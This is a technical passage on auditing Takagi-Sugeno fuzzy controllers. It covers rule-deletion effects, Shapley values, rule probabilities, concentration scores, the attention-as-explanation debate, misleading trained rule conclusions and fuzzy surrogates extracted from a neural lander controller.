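An engineer who wants a different valve setting in this state needs the last row. Changing rule A's conclusion moves the valve twice as far as changing rule B's by the same amount, because each conclusion affects the action in proportion to its share. An auditor checking whether a suspect rule made a difference needs the removal effect. If a reviewer had objected to rule A, for instance, the auditor could reply that the valve would still have been at 50% without it. Contributions are useful for checking the arithmetic.

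Rule A's removal effect of zero applies only to this state. Half a degree colder, the valve opens to 50.9%, but the other two rules average 52.3%, so rule A lowers the opening by 1.4 points. At 2 degrees below target with a steady temperature, only rule A is active. Deleting it would make the controller divide by zero, so the removal effect is undefined unless the designer specifies what the controller does when no rule applies. Raising rule A's conclusion by 10 points still works there and moves the valve by the full 10 points.

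Deleting a rule also differs from retraining without it. Training fitted the other rules to work alongside rule A, so they would probably have different conclusions if rule A had never existed. The removal effect also doesn't describe what happens next in the tank. A valve at 54.3% would warm the liquid faster, which would change the next state and every rule's firing strength. Finding a rule's effect on the temperature an hour later requires running the whole loop again without the rule, usually in simulation.

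### Deleting rules in groups

Deleting rules one at a time can miss rules that substitute for one another. Deleting rule B alone opens the valve to 54.3%, while deleting rules A and B together leaves only rule C and opens it to 80%. So without rule B, rule A keeps the valve from opening another 25.7 percentage points, although deleting rule A alone has no effect. Deleting B and C together leaves the valve at 50% because their separate effects run in opposite directions.

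For a group with total share $W$ and share-weighted average conclusion $\bar c$, the effect is $W(\bar c - y)/(1 - W)$. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the number of groups roughly doubles with each extra rule. Three active rules form six groups to test, excluding the empty group and the full set. In a controller with two measurements and 25 rules, triangles that overlap only in pairs allow at most four active rules at once, which form 14 groups. With bell curves, all 25 rules are active and form more than 33 million groups. A computer can still test them all, since each needs only one weighted average, but there are too many results for a person to read.

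Shapley values, from game theory, reduce all the groups to one number per rule. The calculation starts with no rules, adds them one at a time and measures how far each one moves the action. A rule's value is its average effect over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between the action with all the rules and the action with none, and rules that can substitute for one another share their combined effect.

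Someone has to choose the starting point, because the TSK formula gives no action when no rules are included. Starting from a closed valve, the Shapley values are 13.5 points for rule A, 6.3 for rule B and 30.2 for rule C. Starting from 50%, they are −3.2, −10.3 and +13.5. Rule C has the largest value in both cases, although its condition holds only to degree 0.15. This is because rescaling gives rule C all the weight whenever it comes first in the order, and it then opens the valve to 80%, which the real controller would never do in this state.

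The auditor can avoid this by keeping the shares fixed and replacing a missing rule's conclusion with a reference action $r$ instead of deleting the rule. Each rule then moves the action by $w_k(c_k - r)$ regardless of the order in which rules are added, so this amount is its Shapley value and no averaging is necessary. The values equal the contributions, 30, 12 and 8, when the reference is zero, and become 0, −3 and +3 when it is 50%, the action itself.

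For neural networks, the main drawback of such methods is computing time, because each deletion means running the model again. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys ways to approximate the values. For a small set of fuzzy rules, the computing is trivial, but the choice of starting point and of whether to rescale can change which rule ranks highest. An explanation that gives Shapley values without stating those choices is therefore incomplete.

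### The probability that a rule fired

Kosko (2018), in *Additive Fuzzy Systems*, takes a different route and calculates which rule probably fired, given both the state and the output. The calculation treats each conclusion as a spread of possible outputs around a centre, not as a single number. If all the spreads have the same area, the centres average to the action with the firing shares as weights. Bayes' theorem then gives

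$$p(k \mid y, x) = \frac{w_k(x)\, p_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j(x)\, p_j(y)},$$

where $p_k(y)$ is the density that rule $k$'s conclusion assigns to the output $y$. Kosko calls this a practical way to measure each rule's relative importance for a given input.

The tank's conclusions are single numbers, so they need a spread before the formula applies. With bell curves whose standard deviation is 10 points, the probabilities at 50% are 77% for rule A, 23% for rule B and 0.1% for rule C. This is almost the reverse of the removal effects. The probability is high when a rule has a large share and its conclusion is close to the output, while the removal effect is zero when the conclusion equals the output. Rule C's conclusion is far from 50%, so its probability is almost zero and deleting it moves the valve.

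The formula assumes that the system picks one rule at random, with the shares as probabilities, and then draws an output from that rule's conclusion. The controller instead averages all the active rules every time, so it never selects a single rule. The probabilities also depend on the standard deviation, which never affects the action. Doubling it to 20 points leaves the valve at 50% in this state and doesn't change the setting in any other state, but rule A's probability falls to 67% and rule C's rises to nearly 4%.

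The formula is more useful when $y$ comes from somewhere other than the controller. Suppose an experienced operator, in the same state, set the valve to 78%. With the narrower curves, rule C's probability would be 89%, so rule C best matches what the operator did. Some training methods use these probabilities to decide which rule to adjust most for each example.

Panda and Kosko (2021), in *Bayesian Pruned Random Rule Foams for XAI*, use the probabilities to explain single decisions. For an image of a deer, they identify the 621st of 1,000 rules as the one that contributed most. They suggest finding the rule "most responsible for the mistake" in the same way when the system gets an image wrong. They did not delete the rule in either case to see whether the answer changed.

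They did run a deletion experiment, but on whole fuzzy systems rather than single rules. They trained 24 of these systems to imitate a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and combined them into one. Dropping the 20 least probable systems for each image raised accuracy from about 95.9% to 96.52%, close to the network's 96.62%. Permanently dropping the least accurate systems helped less. The probabilities therefore help show which systems to rely on for a given image. But the experiment measured only accuracy, not how far any one rule moved an output.

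### Scoring how concentrated a trace is

An auditor with thousands of logged actions may want one number for each trace. Araballi and colleagues call their sum of squared firing shares Fuzzy Rule Activation Density (FRAD):

$$\text{FRAD}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)^2.$$

They adapted the score from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. With $N$ rules, the score runs from $1/N$, when all are equally active, to 1, when only one is active. Its inverse is roughly the number of rules a reader has to consider, so the tank's score of 0.46 corresponds to about two rules.

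The formula doesn't include the rules' conclusions. If rules B and C also opened the valve 50%, the score would still be 0.46, and deleting any one rule would change nothing. If rule A closed the valve completely, the score would still be 0.46, but the action would be 20%, and deleting rule A would raise it to 50%. FRAD therefore gives better scores when few rules are active, which makes a trace quicker to read, but it doesn't measure whether those rules affected the action. It also ignores absolute firing strength, so a state covered by only one rule gets a perfect score even if that rule fires at a strength of 0.01.

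In rules that imitate a network landing a simulated spacecraft, triangles averaged a score of 0.814 and bell curves 0.723, with almost the same fidelity. This supports the researchers' expectation that triangles leave fewer rules to read. However, the score printed for their example state doesn't match their formula. Two rules fire at strengths of about 0.7 and 0.28, and the printed score is 0.89, which they call highly focused. Dividing each strength by their sum, 0.98, gives shares of 0.714 and 0.286, and adding the squares of those shares gives 0.51 + 0.08 = 0.59. With two rules, a score of 0.89 would require one to be about 16 times as strong as the other, but here it is only two and a half times as strong. The stronger rule still carries most of the weight, but an auditor who ignored the other would leave out more than a quarter of it.

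The weighted spread of the rules' conclusions around the action, $\sum_i w_i (c_i - y)^2$, covers part of what FRAD leaves out, though Kosko recommends it for another purpose. For the tank it is 0 + 30 + 90 = 120, and its square root is about 11 percentage points. The spread is zero when all active rules agree and large when the action is a compromise between rules that disagree. Kosko takes a large spread as a sign that the system is guessing between its rules, and argues that an engineer who doesn't disclose this could in principle be liable for negligence. Reporting the spread next to FRAD would at least show whether a trace's minor rules repeat the main one or oppose it.

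### The same dispute about attention

In 2019, language researchers argued publicly about whether the weights in an average explain the result. An attention layer computes $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on word $t$ and $h_t$ is a list of numbers representing that word. This is the TSK formula with words in place of rules, and each word's list in place of a rule's single conclusion. People highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the output.

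Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They deleted each word in turn, measured the change in the output and compared the ranking of these changes with that of the attention weights. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on task and class. They also searched for different attention weights that gave the same output. For one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

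Shares of 0 for rule A, 0.75 for rule B and 0.25 for rule C would also set the valve to 50%. By Jain and Wallace's reasoning, someone could use these shares to give an equally good explanation in which the temperature being slightly low played no part.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained part of the network computes the weights, so anyone who swaps them freely is no longer describing the same network. The tank illustrates their point. Rule A is inactive only when the temperature is at or above the target, or at least 10 degrees below it. In the first case, rule C is inactive too. In the second, rule C holds to degree 0.7 or more, and rule B can never be three times as strong as that. So no state of the tank produces the alternative shares.

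They also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They questioned some of the test cases too. When they forced all the weights to be equal, a news-sorting network scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights, so that task could hardly show whether attention mattered. For finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital notes, however, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. An auditor can run the same check on a controller. Equal shares would open the tank's valve to 56.7%, so the shares do make a difference there.

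Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks that made nearly the same predictions with different weights, although the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's examples. The replacement weights were also less informative. A simpler model that processed each word separately scored 0.905 on film reviews when guided by the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the replacements. The original weights were clearly the better guide on three of four tasks, so learned weights are not arbitrary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with word deletions convincing and did not challenge it, and that result matters most for anyone reading weights as effects.

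Jain and Wallace suspected that the low agreement came from their networks mixing the words before averaging them, so the numbers at the position of "waste" already include information about the rest of the review. In networks that process each word separately, agreement with the deletion test was higher by about 0.375 on average. TSK rules resemble these simpler networks because one rule's conclusion contains nothing from the other rules, which makes a rule trace better evidence than an attention map. This separation doesn't help with rule A, though, because removing it has no effect when the other rules average to the same value.

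*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments. Researchers now mostly test how well the weights predict the result of an intervention, rather than debate whether they are explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a word's influence as the effect of removing it. Large language models compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, and averaging them predicts removal effects well for some models and badly for others. The researchers ran 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples and used the results to learn how much to rely on each set. On new texts, the calibrated weights did about as well as methods that need at least 32 deletions for every text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image, where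 the weights also became useful after they were checked against deletions.

Other work explains why raw weights fail. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply each attention weight by the relative size of the item it applies to and by how closely that item's direction matches the output's. For single numbers such as valve positions, this reduces to $w_k c_k / y$, the rule's contribution as a fraction of the action. The tank's rules would score 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. In one language model, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in this measure, or 44.9% when the first word of each text was left out. The first position often receives a lot of attention but holds very small numbers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that read images, where such positions receive 29 to 77% of the attention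 within the image but supply 3 to 16% of the output's size. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) calls it a category error to treat the most attended items as uniformly relevant when they include these positions.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that their measure identified important words better than raw attention did in every deletion test. They deleted an item by setting its numbers to zero without sharing out its weight. Contributions describe the effect of that intervention, so the test suits the measure. They also found that an item with a small contribution can have a real effect. Shrinking the first position's numbers towards zero made the language model's predictions worse, because those numbers point against the rest and cancel some of the noise from weakly attended words. Similarly, the safety rule that closes the valve has a large removal effect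 even though its contribution is zero.

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built an attention network that forecasts irregularly timed measurements, such as those from intensive care patients. They report that erasing attention in tests confirmed that the network's explanations are faithful. An auditor could test a controller over a year of logs by deleting the strongest rule in each state and comparing the effect with that of deleting the weakest. But a good result would be an average over many states, so there could still be individual actions, like the valve's 50%, where deleting the strongest rule changes nothing.

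## Checking that a rule does what its text says

Deleting a rule shows how much the rule changed the controller's action, but not whether its text is true. People use the text to predict what the controller will do next, so an auditor has to check those predictions too. A rule can be active and have a large effect even when its text gives the wrong direction for the controller's response.

Rules with linear conclusions make the most specific predictions. The linear version of the tank's rule A gives a valve opening of 41% plus 2 percentage points for every degree below target, so a reader would expect the valve to open 2 points further for each degree the tank cools. But at 4.5 degrees below target, the controller opens the valve at a rate of 3.2 points per degree.

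### Two ways an input changes the action

The action is the average $u = \sum_i w_i f_i$. When a measurement $x$ changes, the conclusions $f_i$ change, and so do the firing shares $w_i$. The product rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{du}{dx} = \sum_i w_i \frac{df_i}{dx} + \sum_i \frac{dw_i}{dx} f_i.$$

The first sum is the average of the rules' own slopes, which appear in their text. The second sum comes from weight shifting between rules, which does not appear in any rule's text. *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers* (Zhou and Gan, 2009) splits the response in the same way.

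For the tank, rule A has a share of 0.6 and a slope of 2, and the other two rules have constant conclusions, so the rules' own slopes contribute 1.2 points per degree. The other 2 points per degree come from changes in the shares. As the tank gets colder, rule B (open 40%) loses share, mostly to rule C (open 80%). In a controller with only constant conclusions, the whole response comes from such changes.

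The speed of the shift depends on how fast each firing strength $\alpha_i$ grows in relation to its size. With $g_i = \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\frac{d\alpha_i}{dx}$ and $\bar g$ for the share-weighted average of these rates,

$$\frac{dw_i}{dx} = w_i\,(g_i - \bar g).$$

The shares always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and the second sum equals $\sum_i \frac{dw_i}{dx}(f_i - u)$. This sum is zero when all active rules give the same action and can be large when they disagree. The rules' slopes may therefore not describe the controller when the rules' conclusions are spread widely around the action.

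### Both rules rise and the action falls

Take a controller with one input and two rules:

- Rule P: IF $x$ is near 0 THEN $u = x + 5$.
- Rule Q: IF $x$ is near 1 THEN $u = x$.

Both conditions use bell curves, $\exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$, with centres $c$ at 0 and 1 and a width $\sigma$ of 0.5. According to both texts, the action rises by 1 for each unit of $x$. At $x = 0.5$ the calculation goes as follows:

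1. The input is equally far from both centres, so each rule has a share of 0.5. The conclusions are 5.5 and 0.5, and the action is 3.
2. Both rules have a slope of 1, so the average slope is 1.
3. For a bell curve, $g_i = (c_i - x)/\sigma^2$. This gives −2 for rule P and +2 for rule Q, with an average of 0. Rule P therefore loses share at a rate of 1 per unit of $x$, and rule Q gains it at the same rate.
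4. The shift contributes −1 × 5.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −5.
5. The total response is 1 − 5 = −4.

The recomputed action is 3.39 at $x = 0.4$ and 2.61 at $x = 0.6$, which confirms the direction. Both rules also affect the result, since the action would be 0.5 without rule P and 5.5 without rule Q.

The action falls throughout the range from $x = -0.22$ to $x = 1.22$, which includes both centres. At $x = 0$, rule P fires at full strength and has 88% of the weight, but the action still falls by 1.1 per unit of $x$. So checking that one rule dominates the trace isn't enough.

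If the curves are half as wide, the texts give the wrong direction only between 0.23 and 0.77, but the action falls more steeply, by 19 per unit at 0.5. The two conclusions differ by 5 everywhere, so the action has to drop somewhere between the two rules, however narrow the curves are. To remove the drop, a designer would have to change the conclusions so that they agree where the rules meet.

An auditor should also take the formula for the curves from the controller's code. Some programs leave out the factor of 2 in the bell curve's formula, so the same "width of 0.5" gives a response of −9 instead of −4.

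### Accurate wholes with meaningless parts

Training can produce conclusions like these because it usually scores only the final output. Engineers still learn to read each conclusion as describing what happens in its rule's region. A slide in TU Delft's *Lecture 2 Fuzzy Control II* calls conclusions "approximate local linear models of the system". Stated precisely, the claim is that a conclusion is a linearisation, the straight-line approximation that matches a system's value and slopes at one point.

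Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000) examined that claim in *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*. Their rules predict a plant's motion rather than choose actions, but they use the same TSK average, and engineers design controllers from such rules. Johansen et al. prove that readable rules exist. If every conclusion is a true linearisation and the rules cover the states densely enough, the blended model approximates the linearised behaviour as closely as desired along any path the system takes. However, training isn't guaranteed to find those rules.

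A nine-rule model of a vehicle's speed was trained by least squares, which minimises the squared error of the whole model's predictions. The data were 1,000 simulated samples in which the vehicle visited several steady speeds while the throttle varied slightly at each. Five rules covered steady driving and four covered the transitions. The slopes of the transition rules were far from those of the true linearisation, and noise cannot explain the difference because the data had none.

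Johansen and colleagues compared the true linearisation of a pendulum at one moment of its swing with two alternatives that they had found by trial and error. All three predicted nearly the same motion in the region where the rule would apply, so training could give a fuzzy model any of them and it would predict about equally well. But as a description of the pendulum, the true linearisation is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, while both alternatives are unstable.

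Even a correct linearisation can mislead. At one point in the vehicle model, a reader could conclude from the number that multiplies the throttle that a driver should open the throttle to slow down. Johansen and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, even though they derived the number from the vehicle's equations rather than by training. The vehicle isn't at a steady speed there, and the constant in the same formula affects its acceleration far more than any change of throttle, so the multiplier alone is a poor guide to what the vehicle is about to do.

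Shorten, Murray-Smith and colleagues (1998), in *On the interpretation of local models in blended multiple model structures*, found a faulty component in an accurate model. They stimulated a rabbit muscle with randomly timed electrical pulses, held its length constant and recorded its force. A blend of six linear models reproduced the force very well, but one of the six was unstable. With random pulses, the system never stayed in that linear model's region long enough for the instability to matter. When the researchers applied a steady burst of 37 pulses per second, the unstable linear model stayed active and the predicted force drifted away. They then made that linear model stable by hand and refitted its constants. The new blend matched the original recordings about as well and no longer drifted.

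Shorten and colleagues also warn that the right formula for the slope depends on where the rules came from. They derived local models from small disturbances of a simulated helicopter at each knot of airspeed from hover to 10 knots. Averaging these models gave sensible behaviour at the speeds in between. Adding the term for shifting weights gave nonsense, because each local model already described the helicopter's complete response. But that term belongs in the calculation for a controller whose rules jointly compute the action, because the valve follows the weighted average itself.

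Designers can also deliberately write rules whose text doesn't match the system's behaviour, in order to use fewer rules. Johansen and colleagues point out that when a system multiplies two quantities, only one of them has to appear in the conditions. Rules such as "IF $x$ is near 3 THEN the output is 3 times $v$", with evenly overlapping triangular membership functions, reproduce the product of $x$ and $v$ exactly. But each conclusion, read alone, implies that $x$ has no effect within its rule's region.

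### Why the problem is worst away from equilibrium

A system at equilibrium, such as a vehicle at constant speed, doesn't change unless something disturbs it, so a rule for that state has to predict zero change there. This fixes the rule's constant, and the slopes have to account for everything that happens after a disturbance. Away from equilibrium, the system is already moving, and a constant alone can predict most of the movement. Shorten and colleagues note that almost any slope can then give the right value at a chosen point if the constant makes up the difference.

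Suppose a rule for a very cold tank learns from start-ups, and the logs show the valve 90% open whenever the tank is close to 20 degrees below target. Three conclusions fit equally well at that point:

- Open the valve 90%.
- Open the valve 50%, plus 2 points for every degree below target.
- Open the valve 130%, minus 2 points for every degree below target.

The last one closes the valve as the tank gets colder. It would be hard to tell from the others in data where the temperature stays close to 20 degrees.

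Johansen and colleagues give three reasons why real data seldom resolve this question. Plants spend much less time in transition than in steady operation. During a transition, the main movement is much larger than the small variations that reveal a slope, so it dominates the squared error. And operators often can't allow extra disturbances then. A controller trained on ordinary logs would have the same problem during start-ups and emergencies, when people may most want to know why it acted.

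### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Better data helped the vehicle model most directly. Johansen and colleagues added 1,000 samples with large, rapid throttle changes that kept the vehicle in transition. Ordinary least squares then produced a model that predicted better as a whole and had rules closer to the true linearisations. Where such an experiment is impossible, they suggest changing the training:

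- **Constraints** forbid conclusions that contradict what engineers know. For the vehicle, they required that more throttle never reduce acceleration and that no rule be unstable. The transition rules became more accurate, and the rules for steady driving hardly changed.
- **Regularisation** adds a penalty when neighbouring rules have very different conclusions. The transition rules improved somewhat, although neighbouring rules for this vehicle really should differ. The penalty introduced an error but removed a larger one, because the rules no longer depended so heavily on small details of the data.
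- **Local weighting** fits each rule separately and gives each sample a weight equal to the rule's firing share. The resulting rules came close to the true linearisations even with the original 1,000 samples, and the loss in overall accuracy was not significant.

Murray-Smith, Johansen and Shorten turned to Gaussian processes in a companion paper, *On Transient Dynamics, Off-Equilibrium Behaviour and Identification in Blended Multiple Model Structures*. A Gaussian process fits a smooth function to the data without any rules, and engineers can derive local linear models from that function afterwards. The method works well with ambiguous data but needs a lot of computing.

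Accuracy can suffer much more than it did for the vehicle. Zhou and Gan compared several training methods on ten noisy versions of an artificial signal. One method merges fuzzy sets that are too similar. Another adds each rule's own error to the training objective, in a proportion that the designer chooses. Their own method reshapes the membership functions so that each is close to 1 over most of its region and falls steeply at the edges. They measured the error of the whole model and the misfit between each rule and the whole model near the rule's centre:

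| Training method | Error of the whole | Misfit of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Merging similar sets | 0.63 | 3.14 |
| 10% weight on the rules' own errors | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 60% weight on the rules' own errors | 1.21 | 0.37 |
| Zhou and Gan's reshaped sets | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Merging produced the most accurate model but by far the worst rules. To plot its rules for one data set, Zhou and Gan needed a scale from −150 to 300, compared with −10 to 8 for their own method. So training can produce rules with clearly separate fuzzy sets but conclusions far from the model's output.

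They repeated the comparison on a steam heat exchanger, predicting the temperature of the water leaving it. Their own method had a test error of 0.25. Giving the rules' own errors a weight of 60% raised the test error to 17.2, although the recorded temperatures varied only between about 93 and 99. An error that large suggests that training failed altogether, so it isn't a fair estimate of how much accuracy is usually lost by making rules readable.

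Zhou and Gan's method lost only about 6% in accuracy on the artificial signal compared with merging. But steeper edges, like the narrower curves for rules P and Q, concentrate the shift between rules at the borders. Zhou and Gan's measure of misfit covers only the area around each rule's centre, so it could miss an abrupt change at a border.

### When the words stop matching the sets

Conditions can mislead as well, because training moves the membership functions but doesn't change their labels. Suppose the sets for "low" and "medium" drift until they coincide. One rule opens the valve 80% when the temperature is low, and another opens it 20% when the temperature is medium. Both rules now fire equally in every state, so together they act as one rule that opens the valve 50%, but a trace would show two opposing rules. Any other pair of outputs with the same average, such as 60% and 40%, would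 open the valve by the same amount, so training can't determine the individual values.

Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, define interpretability as the possibility of estimating a system's behaviour by reading only its rules, and they stress that fuzzy systems do not have this property by definition. They turn part of it into a test that a computer can run. For the words "small", "medium" and "large", the fuzzy sets have to meet three conditions:

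1. The sets lie in the same order as the words.
2. Each set rises to a peak or plateau and then falls, with no second peak.
3. The degrees of membership add up to 1 for every measurement.

Bodenhofer and Bauer point out that order alone isn't enough, because three identical sets would pass. Their full test is so strict that it would reject the tank's words, which most people could still use. The words would fail because, at 5 degrees below target, the tank counts as slightly low to degree 1 and as very low to degree 0.2, which adds up to more than 1. The order condition is more urgent for an auditor, since a "medium" below "low" would mislead anyone.

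Rule weights change a rule's meaning less visibly. Some systems multiply each rule's firing strength by a trained number. If rule C had a weight of 3, its strength in the original example would rise from 0.15 to 0.45 and the valve would open to 55% instead of 50%. The printed condition would still read "very low". Nauck's *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2000) shows that a designer can replace such weights with equivalent changes to the fuzzy sets, which makes their effect visible. For rule C, the curve for "very low" would have to peak at 3, although membership should not exceed 1. Nauck recommends training the fuzzy sets directly instead of using weights. For Mamdani systems, *Interpretability, Interpolation and Rule Weights in Linguistic Fuzzy Modeling* (2011) reports that designers can remove various kinds of weights without losing information.

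In *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, Hüllermeier (2017) makes a broader criticism under the heading "The myth of interpretability". In one example, a textile expert used eight rules to describe how dye concentration, temperature and time determine the colour of polyester. The expert understood the model because they had produced it. When a program fits the rules to data, people use a model that nobody had in mind. The fuzzy sets then depend on a random sample and perhaps on a few outliers, and training adjusts them for accuracy rather than meaning. Showing users the exact curves of these sets may overwhelm them, while showing only words requires labels that fit the sets. Hüllermeier concludes that current methods produce models "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model", and often less so.

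This argument is based on experience, not an experiment. Part of it is about size, since the number of rules grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs, and many rules interact in ways that are hard to follow. Hein and colleagues' two-rule controller for balancing a pole avoids that problem, but the objection about labels still applies to small systems because training can make even a few sets drift from their labels just as easily.

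### Forcing the sets apart

One reply to such criticism is to make separation part of the training. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, published a method called X-ANFIS in February 2026. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Least squares sets the rules' constant conclusions.
2. A gradient step adjusts the centres and widths of the membership functions to make predictions more accurate.
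3. A further step moves only the centres, so that neighbouring sets approach a target distance.

The distance between two fuzzy sets with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ is $D = \sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}$, with every input scaled to the range 0 to 1. The target is 0.5.

X-ANFIS also replaces the usual bell curve with a Cauchy curve, $1/\left(1 + \left(\frac{x-c}{\gamma}\right)^2\right)$, which has a similar shape but falls off more slowly. Narrow bell curves are easy to tell apart but hard to train. On data from a power plant, models using bell curves with a starting width of 0.25 explained 94% of the variation in output, but those with a starting width of 0.0625 predicted far worse than always guessing the average. Models using Cauchy curves explained about 94% at every starting width.

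The researchers trained 5,032 models on nine public data sets. Only ten were X-ANFIS models, while 5,000 used a rival method that adds accuracy and distance into one score, with many weightings. In the main comparison, with five rules per model, ordinary training gave average distances between 0.08 and 0.16, and X-ANFIS gave 0.50 on all nine data sets. On eight of them, the share of variation X-ANFIS explained was within 3 percentage points of the share under ordinary training. On the ninth, on noise from aircraft wings, it fell from 56% to 43%. The rival method did much worse. On the power plant data, its distance exceeded 0.25 only when it explained less than 80% of the variation.

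Small models can therefore have readable labels without losing much accuracy, but the distance measure can give a large distance to sets that are hard to tell apart in words. For example, two sets with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 are 0.5 apart, but it would be hard to find a different word for each. Five centres between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.25 apart on average. If the centres stayed in that range, as the researchers specify, neighbouring widths must have differed by at least 0.25 on average for the distance to reach 0.50. The method also worked poorly with 50 rules, which could not all be distinct and still cover the range sensibly.

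Distinct labels don't make the rest of a rule true. If the input for rules P and Q runs from −0.5 to 1.5, scaling it puts their centres exactly 0.5 apart, so they meet the target, but both still give the wrong direction. Distinct labels also don't show what causes what. "High" and "low" pump current are easy to tell apart, and the valve opens 5 points further for every extra ampere, as rules D and E would lead a reader to expect. But the valve still opens too far when the bearing seizes. All nine data sets were prediction problems, so the experiments didn't test X-ANFIS in a controller.

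### A list of checks

Auditors can test for most of these failures without using the plant. The quickest test is to change one input slightly and recompute the action. With triangular membership functions, they should try both increasing and decreasing the input, because the response can change abruptly at a corner.

| Check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Change one input slightly and compare the response with the active rules' slopes | The action moves the other way, or much further than the slopes imply |
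| Calculate the spread of the active rules' conclusions | The spread is large where weight shifts quickly between rules |
| Compare each rule's conclusion with the controller's action near the rule's centre | The rule is far off, although the controller as a whole is accurate |
| Train again from another starting point or on part of the data | The actions stay nearly the same, but slopes change size or sign |
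| In simulation, keep the system in one rule's region for a long time | The output drifts away, as it did in the muscle model |
| Work out a linear conclusion's full value, including its constant | The constant outweighs any change that the slope could produce |
| Plot the membership functions under their labels | Sets are out of order or nearly coincide |
| Multiply any rule weights into the membership functions | A curve peaks far above or below 1 |

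## Checking rules that were extracted from another controller

Deleting a rule shows what that rule did only if the rules control the plant, and surrogate rules don't. If someone deletes a rule from a fuzzy copy of a neural network that lands a spacecraft, the thrusters fire exactly as before. The copy's trace therefore can't support a claim like "the network fired the engine because rule 3 was active", since the network doesn't contain that rule.

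A good copy supports only a claim about behaviour, namely that the network's output stayed within a stated distance of the rules' output in the states compared. That can be useful, since a person can read the rules to predict the network's output. A claim about which measurements the network relies on needs experiments on the network itself, such as feeding it altered readings.

### From recorded actions to rules

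Araballi and colleagues extracted rules from a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their procedure has the four steps that most such methods share:

1. **Collect states and actions.** They ran the trained network, recorded 5,000 states with the network's action in each, and set a fifth of them aside for validation.
2. **Partition the states.** K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, divided the states into as many clusters as there were to be rules. Each cluster became one rule's condition. Its centre sets the peaks of the membership functions and its spread sets their widths.
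3. **Fit the conclusions.** For each rule, a regression found the linear formula that best reproduced the recorded actions. Each state counted in proportion to the rule's firing strength there.
4. **Compare.** They measured how closely the rules' output matched the network's.

The second step clusters only the states, so the borders between rules depend on where the spacecraft spends its time and may not fall where the network's behaviour changes. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* describes a method that clusters each state together with the network's output, which makes the borders more likely to fall at those changes.

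### Four rules and sixteen rules for one lander

The lander has eight measurements: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the rate of turning and one contact sensor for each leg. Its two outputs, for the main engine and the side thrusters, run from −1 to 1. Araballi and colleagues compared fuzzy copies of different sizes with a decision tree, which gives one fixed action for each of up to 16 regions, and with a small neural network of 32 hidden units. The results are averages over five runs, and the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error:

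| Copy | Actions matched | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rules, triangles | 97.8% | 0.026 |
| Small network | 96.8% | 0.040 |
| 8 rules, triangles | 95.8% | 0.034 |
| 16 rules, triangles | 81.5% | 0.073 |
| 16 rules, bell curves | 81.4% | 0.061 |
| Decision tree | 60.1% | 0.086 |

The researchers don't define a match. Two continuous outputs almost never agree exactly, so the percentages must depend on a tolerance, and the choice of tolerance could change them a lot. The tree's match rate is 21 percentage points lower than that of the 16 triangular rules, though its typical error is only slightly larger. The two 16-rule copies match equally often, though one's errors are about a fifth larger. Anyone who reports fidelity should therefore give the size of the errors as well as a percentage.

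The set of four rules did best, and even beat the small network that the researchers had presented as the upper limit on fidelity. The researchers suggest that a few dominant modes govern the original network's behaviour, and that 16 rules "over-partition" the states by fitting noise or splitting coherent modes.

Random noise in the recorded actions is unlikely to explain the 16-rule copy's larger error. Noise would limit the accuracy of every copy, and the four-rule copy's error is small enough that there can be very little of it. The mean squared error with 16 rules is nearly eight times as large. Each of the 16 rules also has about 250 training states on average to fit nine numbers per output, which should be enough to average out the noise unless the clusters are very uneven.

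Splitting modes shouldn't do much harm either. A linear formula that describes the network well in a large region also describes it well in each quarter of that region, so sixteen rules could repeat the four good formulas and lose almost nothing. The drop to 81% therefore suggests a fault in the fitting and is weak evidence about how the network works.

One possible fault is in the regression, which keeps slopes small by adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of their squares. Each state's weight is the product of eight membership degrees. If each degree is 0.5, the weight is $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$, so 250 such states count about as much as one state with a weight of 1. The penalty does not shrink when the weights are small. With more rules, each rule has fewer and more closely packed states, so the penalty may flatten the slopes until the conclusions are almost constant, like the decision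 tree's. This would affect both triangles and bell curves.

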